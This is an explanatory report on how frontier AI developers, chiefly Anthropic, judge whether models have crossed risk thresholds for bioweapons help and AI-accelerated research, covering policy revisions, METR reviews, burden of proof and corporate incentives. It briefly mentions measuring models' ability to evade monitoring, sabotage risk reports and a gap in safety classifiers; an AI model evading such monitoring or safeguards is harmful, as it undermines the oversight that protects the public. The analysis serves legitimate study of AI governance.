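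Pachocki proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to using it alone. Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would have outside evaluators work inside the companies. A rule that applied when any one of these measures passed its limit would be harder to avoid but would raise more false alarms.

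OpenAI wants to relax its limits as safety methods improve, but developers would also have to keep tightening a limit on loss just to hold capability steady, because later stages of training keep making models with the same loss more capable. At Ivanov's rate, if the best models would otherwise gain 15 points a year, those held at a fixed loss would still gain about 8.

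## Judge whether a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic has had to judge whether a model had crossed two of its own thresholds, one for help with biological weapons and one for AI that speeds up AI research. Both abilities grew gradually, and for months the evidence was too weak to place a model clearly above or below the threshold. Anthropic's response depended largely on what its policy required in cases of doubt.

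### Help with biological weapons

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable of certain things, such as helping people make biological weapons. It planned to specify the tests beforehand and run them every three months. It wanted the tests to give warning while models were still a sixfold increase in scale short of the threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that when a model crossed an important threshold, the company also hoped to use its evidence to persuade governments and rival developers to act.

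Anthropic soon loosened the plan. In October 2024, it stopped relying on preset tests, which might miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary. It also dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could predict abilities that precisely. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy log that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin. It thought this did little harm while abilities improved smoothly with scale. If abilities had jumped, the lack of a margin would have mattered much more.

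Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set two weapons thresholds. The lower one was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. If Anthropic could not show that a model was unlikely to reach this threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The policy warned that Anthropic might have to do so long before anyone could show that a model was close to the threshold.

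In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards, including programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It did so because it could no longer rule out that its models could give an amateur significant help, although it had not established that they could.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also couldn't argue strongly from those tests alone that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but those results were ambiguous too, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

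Anthropic acted on a doubt that was not enough to persuade anyone else. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could help an amateur make a weapon. The company then has a good reason to put filters on its own product. But a rival that has to pay for the same filters can point to the 80% chance that they are unnecessary, and a legislature that wants to require them of everyone will probably have to show that the danger is real. Filters that work also remove some of the evidence that they were needed, because they prevent the attacks that would have shown it.

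Clearer tests might not have been enough. Anthropic also blames a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth, and says one company may be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. The policy did have some influence, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months and some companies installed similar filters. But the hope that crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger was largely unfulfilled.

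Switching safeguards on does not guarantee that they work. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous content.

Anthropic has also changed what happens at the higher biology threshold, and this change probably matters more than the threshold's new wording. In 2025, it expected models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme to need a new, stronger level of safeguards. Under its July 2026 policy, it plans protections at least as strong as the existing ones, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends a higher standard for the whole industry but will not commit to meeting that standard alone.

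### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has redefined it several times since.

| Policy | What would count as crossing |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower threshold: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Higher threshold: two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
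| February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, but explicitly of progress in AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | AI that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubled rate of progress plausibly due in large part to AI and likely to lead to further acceleration |

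The higher threshold from 2025 rests partly on a guess. Anthropic estimated that each year brought 4.2 times as much training computation, a 2.8-fold gain from more efficient methods and a 3-fold gain from improvements after training. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 35-fold a year, or about 1,200-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. But the 3-fold figure was an informal estimate. Had Anthropic used 2 instead, the threshold would have been about 550, and with 4, about 2,200.

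Anthropic also had a quick way to rule out both 2025 thresholds. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, it was safely below both. This check became much less useful once models could do such tasks, and by November 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5.3 hours.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on whether it judged the threshold to have been crossed. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, it published a completely rewritten policy, and the July version no longer contains an entry-level threshold.

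The April clarification made a large difference because doubling researchers' productivity is much easier than doubling the rate of progress, which also depends on computing power. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. By that estimate, the company would have far exceeded a threshold of doubled productivity without necessarily coming close to doubling its rate of progress.

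The July revision also settled how to treat AI that only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved as ideas became harder to find, but AI kept it at the old rate. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress may stay at that rate. That makes sense if the aim is to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic says is the threshold's purpose. But the company would depend on AI for half of its progress, and the public might well want to know that.

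### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even if none of 20 respondents thinks the model could do their job, as many as 14% of all staff might think it could. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

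METR's more basic objection was that the argument ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, and METR covered them in an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

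By the time the next risk report came out on 14 August, Anthropic was less sure of its rating for automated research, according to ai.rud.is, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products and systems. Brinsa quotes Anthropic as saying publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

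The unpublished report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below 2 but also wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, whose own calculation from one indicator gave 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair because, although both descriptions are accurate, a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3.

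Events moved quickly in November:

- **2 November:** Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report, adds that the company had not determined that any current model exceeded it and was still assessing the data.
- **5 November:** METR published its review of the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.
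- **6 November:** Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed already.
- **10 November:** Anthropic declared in another amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects, so it allows a declaration of this kind. But the declaration did not settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold. The order of events also does not show that METR changed Anthropic's mind, because Anthropic had the right to redact the review and so must have been able to read it before publication.

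Even METR's figures don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the policy can be read in two ways. Cotra compared the current rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's central estimate of the speed-up was about 2, so on her reading Anthropic had crossed. But the policy also requires double "the rate we'd expect", which seems to mean the rate Anthropic would expect today without AI's help. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, so on this stricter reading Anthropic had not yet crossed.

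### What the declaration triggered

Crossing the threshold in 2026 committed Anthropic to less than it would have under the 2025 policy, in which the company promised at least security that could stop a state from stealing the model. The July 2026 policy recommends roughly that level of security for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to reach it on its own.

Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It also wants its staff to become better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments. The company had launched the security projects by April, before the declaration.

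The firmest requirement is outside review. If a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see a nearly complete copy and comment publicly. However, the requirement applies to reports on a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, and if Anthropic bases its declaration on future models, it is unclear whether any current model counts.

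The policy requires Anthropic to delay development only under certain conditions. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its leading competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched their precautions. Neither promise applies in a close race with less careful rivals, although Anthropic says it may still choose to pause.

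### What decided the answers

Anthropic reached different conclusions about biology and research largely because the burden of proof differed. The 2025 biology rule required Anthropic to show that a model was below the threshold, while under the July 2026 research rule the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. In both cases the company thought a crossing was possible but could not establish one, yet it adopted the safeguards in biology and announced "not yet" in research. If it had applied the biology rule to research in August, its own statement that a factor above 2 was plausible would probably have counted as a crossing.

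Estimates also tend to fall just below thresholds. The research indicator came out at 1.97 against a threshold of 2, and Anthropic's biology trials also produced results just under the company's warning level. Anything that rises gradually passes through the values just below a threshold, so these results need not be a sign of manipulation. If a speed-up grows by 0.1 a month and the company can measure it only to within 0.3, nobody can be sure whether it has passed 2 during the six months it takes to rise from 1.7 to 2.3. A company that says "not yet" throughout those months will be right at first and wrong later, without ever having clear evidence that it should change its answer.

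A vague lower bound can hide how close an estimate is to the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, some weeks after the private August report, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. That is consistent with 1.97 but sounds much further from 2.

Meanwhile, Anthropic kept changing the definitions. It published four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between late February and early July 2026. Three of those five changed the research threshold. The last took effect on 8 July, a week before the date the August report applies to. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and readers had asked for the April one. But the April and July revisions both ruled out readings of the threshold under which Anthropic would have crossed it sooner.

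Finally, the people making the judgement have a stake in it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, without which the company claims it would lose to its rivals. A strict threshold on AI research could therefore restrict the work Anthropic thinks it most needs to do.

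But a developer may also have a reason to say a threshold has been crossed. Investors may see faster research as a sign of technical strength, and Anthropic was about to sell them shares when it made the declaration. It filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. It is hard to tell which motive was stronger, which is a good reason to have someone else make the judgement.

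Outside reviewers help, but Anthropic sets some of their terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have redacted or blocked their review. It did neither, and they did not change their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but if it had blocked the review, readers could not have compared it with the company's account.

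### The case for early triggers and revisions

A defender of Anthropic could say that a sensible rule should allow most of this. The company adopted its biology safeguards before it had proof of danger, and it found them feasible at a reasonable cost. It also declared the research threshold met before it was sure that current models had crossed it. A company that waited for certainty would lose the benefit of an early warning.

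Thresholds also need to be revised when people learn that they set them badly. If Anthropic had kept the tests it planned in 2023, it might now be measuring skills that have little to do with the danger. Counting every doubling of productivity as runaway progress would raise the alarm too early, and people might then ignore a later alarm that mattered. Anthropic publishes its changes with explanations, so outsiders can at least see them and object. METR also agreed both times that the overall risk was low, so neither dispute shows that Anthropic failed to guard against a serious danger.

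This defence is convincing for early triggers but only partly so for revisions. An early trigger usually burdens the company, whereas a revision that raises the threshold can save it money or time. A company could fix bad definitions without raising suspicion by announcing the change well before the next assessment and reporting the result under both the old and new wording. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, readers can judge whether the change was justified.

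### Questions to ask about a "not crossed" statement

An outsider usually can't repeat the company's tests, but can still learn a good deal by asking:

- **What happens if the evidence is inconclusive?** If the company has to prove that the model is below the line, "not crossed" is a fairly strong statement. If someone has to prove that the model is above it, the statement may mean only that nobody knows.
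- **What is the estimate, and how uncertain is it?** "Less than 2" is equally true of 1.2 and 1.97. If the range of uncertainty includes the threshold, it would be more accurate to say "too close to tell".
- **Does the comparison match the rule?** The August statement was about how much AI sped up Anthropic's research. The threshold also depends on how current progress compares with the fastest earlier rate, so a speed-up below 2 on one comparison does not settle the other.
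- **Which models does it cover, and on what date?** By the time METR's review of the August report came out, the assessment was sixteen weeks old. The company may also have stronger models in use internally.
- **Would the answer be the same under the previous wording?** If not, the change of wording deserves as much attention as the result.
- **What result would have made the company say "crossed"?** If its models already score near the maximum on its best tests, there may be no such result, and the verdict then rests on judgement.
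- **Who else has seen the evidence?** Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects much of its board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. It also matters whether the company can stop a reviewer from publishing.
- **What would a "yes" have cost?** If it would have delayed a valuable product, the company had a strong reason to find that the model fell short. If it would have changed almost nothing, the more important question is whether the safeguards are adequate on either side of the line.
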